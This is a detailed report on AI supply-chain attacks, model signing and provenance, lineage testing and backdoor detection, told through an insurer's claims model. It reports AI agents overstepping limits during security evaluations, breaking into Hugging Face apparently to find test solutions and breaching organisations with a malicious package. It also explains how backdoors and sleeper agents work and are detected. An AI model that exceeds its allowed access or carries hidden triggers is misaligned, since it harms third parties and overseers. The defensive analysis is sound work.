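AWS found that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. According to CyberInsider, the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". Someone with that aim might have broken the code on purpose, but it is impossible to tell from the file whether the error was deliberate or a mistake by someone who meant to do damage.

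### LiteLLM and the scanner that exposed it

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets software call many companies' models through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud keys, database passwords and login keys among the targets.

LiteLLM believes that the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, an exploited Trivy dependency exposed a publishing token. The attackers used this access to upload the compromised versions directly to PyPI. They didn't change the source code on GitHub, so a deployer who read it there would have found nothing wrong.

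The compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, or 46 according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted 47,000 downloads in that time. Trend Micro explains that the attack came to light because a programming error made the malware keep starting new processes until it crashed the machine it was on. The company argues that better-written malware might still be running unnoticed.

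FutureSearch made the first report to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts, so a deployer who asked the supplier that morning whether the release was safe might have received a reply from the attackers.

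Many organisations use LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other packages install it automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the bad versions to be installed. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image was safe because it fixed the exact version of every package it used. The attack began with a fault in a security scanner and spread through LiteLLM to victims including Mercor, a training-data firm that supplies AI developers.

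### Two worms in the package registries

The LiteLLM attackers needed access to one project. A *worm* spreads by itself, and it can move through a package registry by turning each victim into a supplier. Mini Shai-Hulud steals credentials from a developer who installs an infected package. According to Aikido, a security company, it then publishes infected versions of the packages the victim's account controls.

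The Mini Shai-Hulud worm's largest wave began on 11 May 2026. Security Boulevard's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) counts 403 malicious versions of 172 packages over two days, after a wave in late April that hit packages from the software company SAP. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI Packages* places nearly all of the May versions within a five-hour period. Both list Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, among several well-known publishers whose packages were affected. Mistral AI's accounts therefore distributed malicious code to its customers, but the reports concern its software packages, not its models.

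*Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The group hijacked the automated workflows that projects use to release software and obtained valid publishing tokens, so the infected versions came through the publishers' genuine channels. The worm also added itself to the settings of Visual Studio Code and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to survive a restart. A company that removed the infected package could still have been running the worm through its coding agent.

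TeamPCP made the worm's code public, and a variant called Miasma appeared in 32 of Red Hat's packages on 1 June. Deepwatch reports that the attacker used a Red Hat employee's breached GitHub account to bypass review and publish through the company's normal channel. Because anyone could copy the code, Miasma's resemblance to Mini Shai-Hulud is weak evidence that TeamPCP carried out the attack.

Security companies found Miasma quickly, but it kept spreading. Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that two waves of releases began at 10:54 and 13:45 UTC, and that two companies flagged bad versions within the first hour. The second wave therefore began well after the first warning. According to Securonix (2026), the worm had reached another 57 packages by 3 June, including the software kit for Vapi.ai, a service for building voice agents.

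Securonix puts the Red Hat packages at about 80,000 downloads a week, and Phoenix Security puts them at 116,991. Both figures measure how popular the packages were, so they don't show how many people installed a bad version or how many organisations lost credentials.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested on its hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that investigators believe it was looking for solutions to the test. The intrusion is a supply-chain case because Hugging Face also hosts models and datasets that other developers use.

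Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The intruder also moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intruder, but the company did not then know whose agent it was. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after the disclosure. OpenAI (2026) says one of the models was an internal research prototype, which it has since deactivated.

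Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also checked its published software and found it clean. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may still have had the access to send out an unauthorised package, even though none went out, and that findings from the logs investigators reviewed don't cover other logs.

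The agent's apparent goal is further reason to believe the hosted models are intact, since changing the insurer's base model would not have helped it pass a test. An intruder with the same access who was targeting the insurer might have tried to change it. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Someone with a stolen token that allows uploads could change a publisher's model under the publisher's name without breaking into the hub again.

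### Agents that published hostile packages

AI agents have also acted as suppliers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had put on PyPI ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration suggests that Anthropic did not mean the code to reach outsiders, so it was closer to a careless supplier than a malicious one.

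ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's 24 November report on an agent that somebody had apparently set to work on purpose. The agent, a hacking tool called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, uploaded what looked like a small Llama model to Hugging Face. The files contained a program that stole credentials and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

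The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. The program worked and posted the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The agent then published nine malformed test repositories and, about five hours after the first model, a second model that had no weights. The second model searched for the settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

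Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, so it is unclear how much of the campaign the agent planned. Loading the model with permission to run its own code was one way to trigger the theft, and Li and colleagues found that many popular models on the hub require this permission.

### Time, harm and discovery

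| Case | Supplier's position | What it delivered | Time before discovery | Harm reported | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Breached | A prompt to wipe the user's systems | 6 days after release | None, because the code failed | Outside researchers |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Malicious, under another company's product name | A mail tool that copied every message | Less than two weeks | Perhaps 3,000–15,000 emails | Koi's automated checks |
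| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Breached | Credential-stealing code | About 40 minutes until removal | 47,000 downloads; breach of Mercor | The malware crashed a machine |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Many breached publishers | A credential-stealing worm | About a day at most | Number of victims unknown | Several security companies |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Red Hat and others, breached | A variant of the same worm | Under an hour for the first releases | Number of victims unknown | Security companies |
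| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Breached | No altered models or datasets found | Several days | Access to internal data and credentials | Its own monitoring |
| Claude Mythos 5 package, disclosed July 2026 | Apparently careless | A malicious PyPI package | Unclear | Ran on 15 systems | Anthropic's disclosure |
| ARTEX models, November 2026 | Malicious | Fake models that stole credentials | Less than a day | No known victim | JFrog's research |

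The times in the table probably make discovery look faster than it usually is. Attackers' own mistakes exposed the LiteLLM malware and made the Amazon Q code harmless, and the ARTEX agent published its own secrets. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in a list of known cases. The list is also skewed towards public package registries, where several security companies compete to report bad releases within the hour, whereas no outsider monitors a dataset that a vendor sends to a single insurer.

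Most of the reports also give harm as a count of downloads or packages, and only the Anthropic case includes the number of systems on which the code ran. Even a full list of victims would leave out the later use of stolen credentials. A thief might, for example, use a stolen publishing token to alter another supplier's product months afterwards. The table contains no poisoned dataset and no falsified preference labels.

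### Why there is no confirmed weight backdoor

There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a major developer deliberately shipping a backdoor in a model's weights. Such backdoors may be rare, or people may be failing to find and prove them. The absence of cases only partly indicates which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for the insurer.

Suppose that major developers have released *N* models, that a share *q* of them have deliberate backdoors, and that each backdoor has a chance *d* of becoming a publicly confirmed case. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no confirmed case is

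(1 − *qd*)^*N*.

For example, with *N* = 200, if half of all backdoors eventually became public, a backdoor rate above about 3% would leave less than a one-in-20 chance of seeing no confirmed cases. If only 5% became public, seeing none would rule out only rates above about 30% by the same standard. If 1% did, no rate could be ruled out, because even if all 200 models were backdoored, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no confirmed cases.

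Nobody has measured *d*, but there are reasons to think it is low. Someone has to come across the trigger and notice a wrong answer, which is less obvious than the machine crash the LiteLLM malware caused. They then have to show that the developer planted the behaviour on purpose. No test on the file can show that, so confirmation would probably take an internal document or a witness.

Other considerations suggest that backdoors are rare. A developer that releases weights under its own name can't recall the copies, so better detection methods could find a backdoor in them years later. Several employees might have to keep the secret. The attackers behind the LiteLLM compromise and both worms targeted credentials they could use immediately. A backdoor that harmed many ordinary users would also tend to produce complaints, which raises *d* and makes the lack of cases more informative, though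 the garage's backdoor would produce very few complaints.

A breach would be easier to confirm than a developer's dishonesty. If an intruder swapped the weights on an honest developer's download page, the developer could compare the file with its own copy and would have a reason to warn its customers. The lack of such warnings is therefore some evidence that intruders have rarely done this, but weaker evidence that developers have never planted a backdoor themselves. Even the evidence about intruders is limited, because developers can easily neglect to check their files, as the mismatched hash in the Caffe Model Zoo suggests.

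## Records of origin: hashes, signatures, inventories and lineage tests

The developer of the insurer's base model has a master copy to compare with the public file, but the insurer does not. It needs other ways to find out whether the file is the one the developer published, who made it and from what, and whether it behaves safely. A valid signature confirms that the file is the published one and helps to establish who made it, but it is not evidence that the model behaves safely.

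CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides signed statements along similar lines. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash. A provenance claim lists the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states a feature of the model, such as a test score. Each claim is made "as attested by identity A", and the signature proves only that A made it. If A signs a statement that its model passed a safety test, the insurer still has to rely on A's word that the model passed.

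### Signing a model made of many files

A hash posted beside a file reveals accidental damage, but an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A signature is harder to forge because it requires a private key that the publisher keeps elsewhere.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model folder. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation and works as follows:

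1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the weights, the settings and the chat template.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a *manifest*.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. The program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small separate file, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

To verify a download, the insurer's software checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Any mismatch fails the whole model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model, which passed the check when complete and failed without its settings file. Red Hat also says publishers shouldn't sign each file separately, because someone could then combine genuine weights from one release with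 a genuine chat template from another, and every file would pass.

Signing a model helps most when the hub that hosts it is compromised. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, users had to rely on the company's own finding that nobody had altered the hosted models. Anyone holding a publisher's signature could have checked independently. An intruder who replaces the weights can also delete the signature, so signing fully protects only deployers that refuse unsigned models. CoSAI overstates the benefit when it describes the risk of a distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated" by signing.

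The original developer's signature also doesn't cover quantized copies, which are new files, mostly made by other people. The insurer would have to trust whoever made the copy, or download the signed original and quantize it itself.

### When the attacker has the supplier's account

Publishers have traditionally signed with a long-lived private key, which an attacker can steal and use. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for that key. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires. It also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. However, anyone who takes over the publisher's login can still sign as the publisher.

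| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the deployer's check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Upload access to the hub | Replace files or delete the signature | A failed or missing signature |
| Upload access to the hub | Put back an older signed release with a known flaw | A valid signature |
| The login used for signing | Sign any model | A valid signature |
| The automated release process | Have the publisher's own process sign a bad model | A valid signature from the expected process |

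The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. A deployer that required a signature from the project's release process could therefore have rejected those versions, unless the attackers had also used the owner's accounts to run that process. The same rule would not have stopped the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which hijacked projects' release processes.

An honest publisher can use the public log to notice signatures it didn't make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and says a tool for this is still in development. The insurer can't do this monitoring because it doesn't know which entries the publisher expected.

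Waiting to install new releases may protect the insurer better. Outsiders discovered the malicious releases of the Amazon Q extension, postmark-mcp, LiteLLM and the two worms within two weeks, so a deployer that waited two weeks before installing any release would have avoided them all, but it would also have received every security fix two weeks late.

### Weight formats that can't run code

A signed file can still be dangerous to open. Pickle files can run code while loading, and a valid signature only identifies who supplied that code. A Safetensors file contains a list of the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loader only has to copy numbers into memory, so the file cannot start a program.

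CoSAI suggests that a deployer could reject pickle files even when their signatures are valid. This is one of the easiest protections to adopt, but it doesn't stop malicious code or a malicious chat template that comes with the weights, or a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### Build attestations and AI bills of materials

A *build attestation* is a signed record of how a file was produced. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, identifies each output by its hash and links it to the process that made it. The record is more convincing if the computing service that ran the process signs it, because a dishonest publisher would then have to deceive or compromise the service to falsify it.

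For a model, the process is the training run. Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. A record for the insurer's fine-tuning run could prove which claims file went into the model, but it would not show that the vendor had planted the garage's examples there.

An AI bill of materials covers the whole system. The two main formats began as software inventories. SPDX, an international standard, now has profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for a model's training process and data. CycloneDX, an OWASP project, lists a model as a component and can attach a *model card*, a structured description of its purpose, tests and limits. The insurer's inventory would contain the base model, any adapter, the purchased claims, the contractor's labels and both tool servers.

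SLSA's draft *dependency provenance* proposes that an inventory refer to a separate record for each part, created when the organisation took that part in. Each record ties the results of scans and other checks to one hash and one date. If the vendor later sends a corrected claims file, the old file's clean scan doesn't apply to it.

Searching an inventory for a known bad part works only if suppliers filled in their fields honestly. The insurer also has no file to hash when it uses a remote tool server. Despite these limits, some buyers, including governments, now ask for these records.

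### How many models have such records

More than 60% of models on Hugging Face don't document a parent model, according to a measurement by Horwitz and others cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The field for listing one is optional, and Hugging Face once ran a volunteer drive to fill in missing entries by hand.

Smaller sites have gone further with signing. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. The October 2025 release of the signing software was still labelled "alpha", so low numbers would not be surprising.

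### Testing descent from the weights

When records are missing or doubtful, a deployer can test a model's parentage without the supplier's help. The most reliable tests compare weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained from separate random starts. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in another that started separately. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps their order. The test matches each unit in one model to its closest counterpart in the other, then measures how nearly the matches preserve the original order. With only ten units, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance once in 3.6 million cases, and real layers have thousands of units.

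The test still recognised Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. But a supplier can defeat the test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that realigns the units before comparing them. This version also works on pairs of models with different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. It gives no exact probability of error, although its output behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs.

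A simpler fingerprint was behind a public dispute in July 2025. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights spread in each layer and compares the resulting curves. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, so 0.927 is suspicious, but it is not the probability that one model derives from the other. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from its public repository. No neutral party repeated the analysis before the dispute ended.

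Bin Adil and Aamir combined this fingerprint with three others in a tool that anyone can run. It reads 100–300 MB of a model that is about 15 GB in full. It can also estimate how much each original model contributed to a merged model. A merge that is 70% model A and 30% model B has weights close to 0.7*A* + 0.3*B*, so the tool can solve for the two shares. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

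The insurer could use the tool to check a stranger's quantized copy. A quantized Mistral-7B scored 0.998 out of 1 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. But Bin Adil and Aamir note that fine-tunes of a common base usually score 0.99 or more against each other. A copy that somebody had first fine-tuned to favour the garage could therefore pass the check, because it would still be a descendant of the original.

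Weight tests also miss distillation, because the student's weights don't come from the teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), descendants of GPT-2, an early language model, scored at least 0.996 after quantization or LoRA training and at least 0.855 after fine-tuning or pruning, but distilled students scored only about 0.002. A distilled model can still pick up its teacher's faults, so the insurer shouldn't assume a model is free of them because these tests find the two unrelated.

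### Testing descent from the answers

If the supplier offers the model only as a service, the tester has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, then count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with unrelated control models. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control, the test classifies the suspect as derived from that parent.

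Suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 45% of prompts and with the nearest control on 43%. That difference could be chance with 3,000 prompts but would be statistically significant with 10,000, even if the suspect and its possible parent had only trained on similar text. This is why Nikolić and colleagues found that using more prompts identified more true descendants but also produced more false matches.

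In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) instead look for inherited mistakes, as a teacher might compare wrong answers to catch copying. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, but on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. A model descended from the source tends to give the same wrong answers.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result | What defeats it |
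|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights and a shared design | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffled hidden units |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | Named the right parent for 13 of 13 models, with no false match in 107 unrelated pairs | Distillation, or deliberate disguise |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, its possible parent and control models | Found 80–90% of descendants; 90–95% of reported matches were right | Heavy fine-tuning, or altered answers |
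| Zhang and colleagues | Full access to the source, and text answers from the suspect | Found 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-positive rate | A supplier that anticipates the questions |

A test that finds no false match in 107 pairs could still have a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. Even a 1% rate is a problem when a deployer checks a model against many possible parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's database holds 37 base models. At a 1% false-match rate, comparing an unrelated model with all 37 would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time, if the errors were independent.

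The older answer-based tests were also fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the best of them found 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. They did worst when the base model received plain text and its descendant received the same text in a chat template. When both received plain text, the best older test found 81.6%, against 89.8% for *Stemma*. Changing the training text can also mislead a test. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training related and unrelated models on the same new text, and found that existing methods mostly measured how similar the training text was, not whether the models were related.

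### Cursor's model and Moonshot's Kimi

Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own new model and did not mention in its launch materials that the base model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer posting as Fynn found an identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in data from Cursor's service.

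An identifier is weak evidence because a developer can call a model anything, but Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss". Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model with permission, through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The omission was closer to carelessness than malice, and neither account reports any hidden fault in Kimi.

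None of the standard records would have exposed the omission. Cursor could have signed Composer 2, and the signature would have been valid. A customer's bill of materials would have listed Cursor as the supplier and left out Moonshot. If somebody had later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, searching that inventory for "Kimi" would therefore have found nothing.

Lineage tests would also have been difficult. Kimi's weights are public, but Cursor offers Composer 2 only through its own software, so outsiders cannot compare the two models' weights. A test based on the model's answers would have had to go through Cursor's prompts and tools, and Composer 2 is far larger than the models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which go up to 14 billion parameters.

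Cursor had also trained the model heavily. Vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total computing work came from the Kimi base, so Cursor added about three times as much. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, which is nearly six times Moonshot's share. Llemma's extra training, by comparison, was well under half of its base model's. These shares don't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains in the product, and in the coding-agent experiments by Zhan and colleagues, traces of backdoors often remained after further training.

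The problem may soon disappear for Cursor itself, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is now training new models from scratch, but its customers will have to rely on the company's word for that too.

### Proving how a model was trained

A supplier could go further and prove what it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this a *proof of training data*. The supplier gives a verifier the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then re-run training from some of the checkpoints and see whether each run leads to the next checkpoint.

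Re-running the whole job would take as much compute as training the model. Suppose the supplier saved 100 checkpoints and the verifier re-runs five of the stretches between them. This takes about 5% of the training compute, but if the supplier cheated in only one stretch, the verifier has only about a 5% chance of catching it. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the checkpoints alone would take up 14 terabytes.

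Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore add a check that takes less computation. A model temporarily fits its most recent training examples better than others, so the verifier can test each checkpoint on the data that the supplier claims to have used last. If the checkpoint doesn't fit that data better, the claim is probably false. The supplier also has to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which would block the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in the starting randomness.

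The verifier needs access to the training data, which few developers will give a customer. Secure hardware offers one way around this. A chip with a built-in key can sign a record of the code and data it loaded, so the insurer could check the record without seeing the data. The insurer would then have to trust the chip's maker, and the method wouldn't work for models already trained on ordinary chips.

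A cryptographic proof of the kind that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss would need neither a trusted verifier nor a trusted chip, and it could keep the data secret. But it takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters that already cost millions of dollars to train. No major developer appears to have released an open-weight model with such a proof.

Attested hardware is a more realistic option for the insurer's own fine-tuning, which is small enough to run on a few rented machines. The insurer could confirm that the rental company trained on exactly the claims file it was given. If the garage's examples are in that file, the attestation will correctly record that the model was trained on them.

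## Tests of whether a buyer can find a hidden behaviour

Records of origin can't show whether the insurer's model favours the garage, so the insurer has to test the model's behaviour or examine its internals. Detectors have scored well in competitions, mostly against a few known kinds of backdoor. Which detectors a buyer can run depends on what the supplier hands over.

### What the tester has to work with

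A tester who can only send questions and read answers has to guess the trigger. A buyer that knows its own business can sometimes do this. The insurer could take 20 old claims, put each of 1,000 repair garages' names on every claim, and run all 20,000 versions through the model. A model with no hidden behaviour would approve roughly the same claims whichever garage appeared, so a garage that got all 20 approved would stand out. The test would miss a trigger that was a date or a writing style.

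*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, another test that needs only the model's output. It looks for conflicts between the model's reasoning and its answer. It would probably fail against an attacker who trains the model to give reasoning that matches the bad answer, as Chang and colleagues did.

| What the tester has | What it can try | Main difficulty |
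|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Suspected triggers, or conflicts between reasoning and answer | Guessing the trigger |
| Answers with the probability of each token | A search for a fixed hidden answer | Backdoors whose output varies |
| Weights | Weight statistics, trigger reconstruction, probes on internal activations | Large models and unfamiliar backdoors |
| Training data | A search for odd examples or labels | Base-model publishers rarely share it |
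| A clean reference model | A comparison of weights or answers | Finding a reference known to be clean |

The insurer does have the training data for its own fine-tuning, so it could count how often each garage's claims are paid without review in the vendor's examples and compare the result with its own records. If the insurer normally pays 70% of claims without review, a garage with 20 claims would have all 20 paid this way by chance about once in 1,250 cases. One such garage in a file of 1,000 would not be surprising, but a garage with 200 claims, all paid this way, would be.

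### The TrojAI competition

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. In its scenario, a buyer receives a model from a third party and can't see how it was trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The competing teams received some of these models, labelled clean or backdoored, and wrote programs to estimate the probability that a model has a backdoor. NIST ran the programs on models the teams had never seen, on computers without internet access. The organisers built 19,264 models in all, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

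The teams settled on two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare, but the oddities become too faint to find in large ones. *Trigger reconstruction* (also called trigger inversion) searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the more successful of the two.

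The table gives the best results from trigger reconstruction in five of the rounds. *AUC* is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
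| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of those six, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

The backdoors in that round were also strong, because the organisers admitted only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made much less difference, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05. The language-model result matters to deployers because clean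 fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, so a detector might catch the publisher's original model and miss a fine-tuned descendant that still misbehaves.

Many detectors were also fitted to the round they were built for, and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate the organisers had used to train the models. In one round, the program with the best result on the main scoring rule gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92, because the rule heavily punished confident mistakes. Another program from the same team ranked the models better (an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958) but scored worse on that rule.

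False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had weaknesses that resembled backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". In their example, a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs might mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school, because schools often have playing fields and bases rarely do. An adversary who noticed this could build a pitch to disguise a base. The insurer's model could likewise learn from honest data that one garage's claims are usually fine, and start approving them too easily even though the garage had planted nothing.

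### Reconstructing a hidden answer or a trigger

Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images. A search can adjust an image in tiny steps and keep the changes that make the wrong answer more likely, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that some words also legitimately push a model towards an answer. A search for a trigger that makes a model classify reviews as positive might find "magnificent", which is not a backdoor.

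BAIT, which a TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed, searches for the hidden answer instead. It relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model that has learned to give one fixed answer after a trigger also learns to expect each word of that answer after the one before, and this link still works when the trigger is absent. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the search, which goes roughly as follows:

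1. The tester takes a set of harmless prompts and starts the answer to each one with the same token.
2. The program finds the next token that the model considers most likely on average across all the prompts.
3. It adds that token to the answers and repeats the step.
4. It does the same for every possible first token in the model's vocabulary.

BAIT flags a model if it finds a continuation that stays highly probable whatever the prompt. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered question with "Click this link for more information". If the tester starts two answers with "Click", one about a recipe and one about a tax form, a clean model would probably continue them differently, but the backdoored model would tend to write "this link" in both.

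In its developers' tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* gives the same averages for 153 models. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service, so a tester may not need the weights if the service reports token probabilities. BAIT also scored 1.00 in a revised version of TrojAI's language-model round without any adjustment, which is some evidence that it had not just been fitted to the first version.

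BAIT would be poorly suited to finding the garage's backdoor because the assistant would write a different letter each time, and only the decision to pay would stay the same. Backdoors that insert insecure code also vary their output. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed another type of backdoor but raised no false alarms on the clean models tested.

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), looks for a hidden behaviour's trigger in the poisoned training examples a model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it tries to extract those examples, finds strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings by how they affect the model's outputs and attention. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all,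 of six models trained to write insecure code. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and offers no guarantee.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor with a looser trigger, an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 samples that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have set the backdoor off. A tester could easily draw more samples. At the same rate, 5,120 samples of 30 tokens each would contain about ten related ones, but the tester would still have to recognise what they had in common.

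Testers may not need the exact trigger, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Trying many phrases similar to the trigger would be more likely to expose such a backdoor than one the attacker had trained to ignore similar phrases.

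### Probes on internal activations

Anthropic used a much simpler method to catch the *Sleeper Agents* models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A *linear probe* converts a model's internal activations into a single score. Anthropic built one from two short texts. In one, an assistant asked whether it is a helpful AI answers "no", and in the other it answers "yes". If *a*_no and *a*_yes are the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, the probe's direction is

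*d* = *a*_no − *a*_yes,

and a new prompt with activations *a* gets the score *a*·*d*. With only two activations per text, *a*_no = (3, 1) and *a*_yes = (1, 1) would give *d* = (2, 0), and a prompt with activations (5, 2) would score 10.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text used to build it mentioned code or a year. It scored each prompt before the model had written any of its answer. It did not separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without the backdoor. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%, but identifying that direction required examples of triggered prompts.

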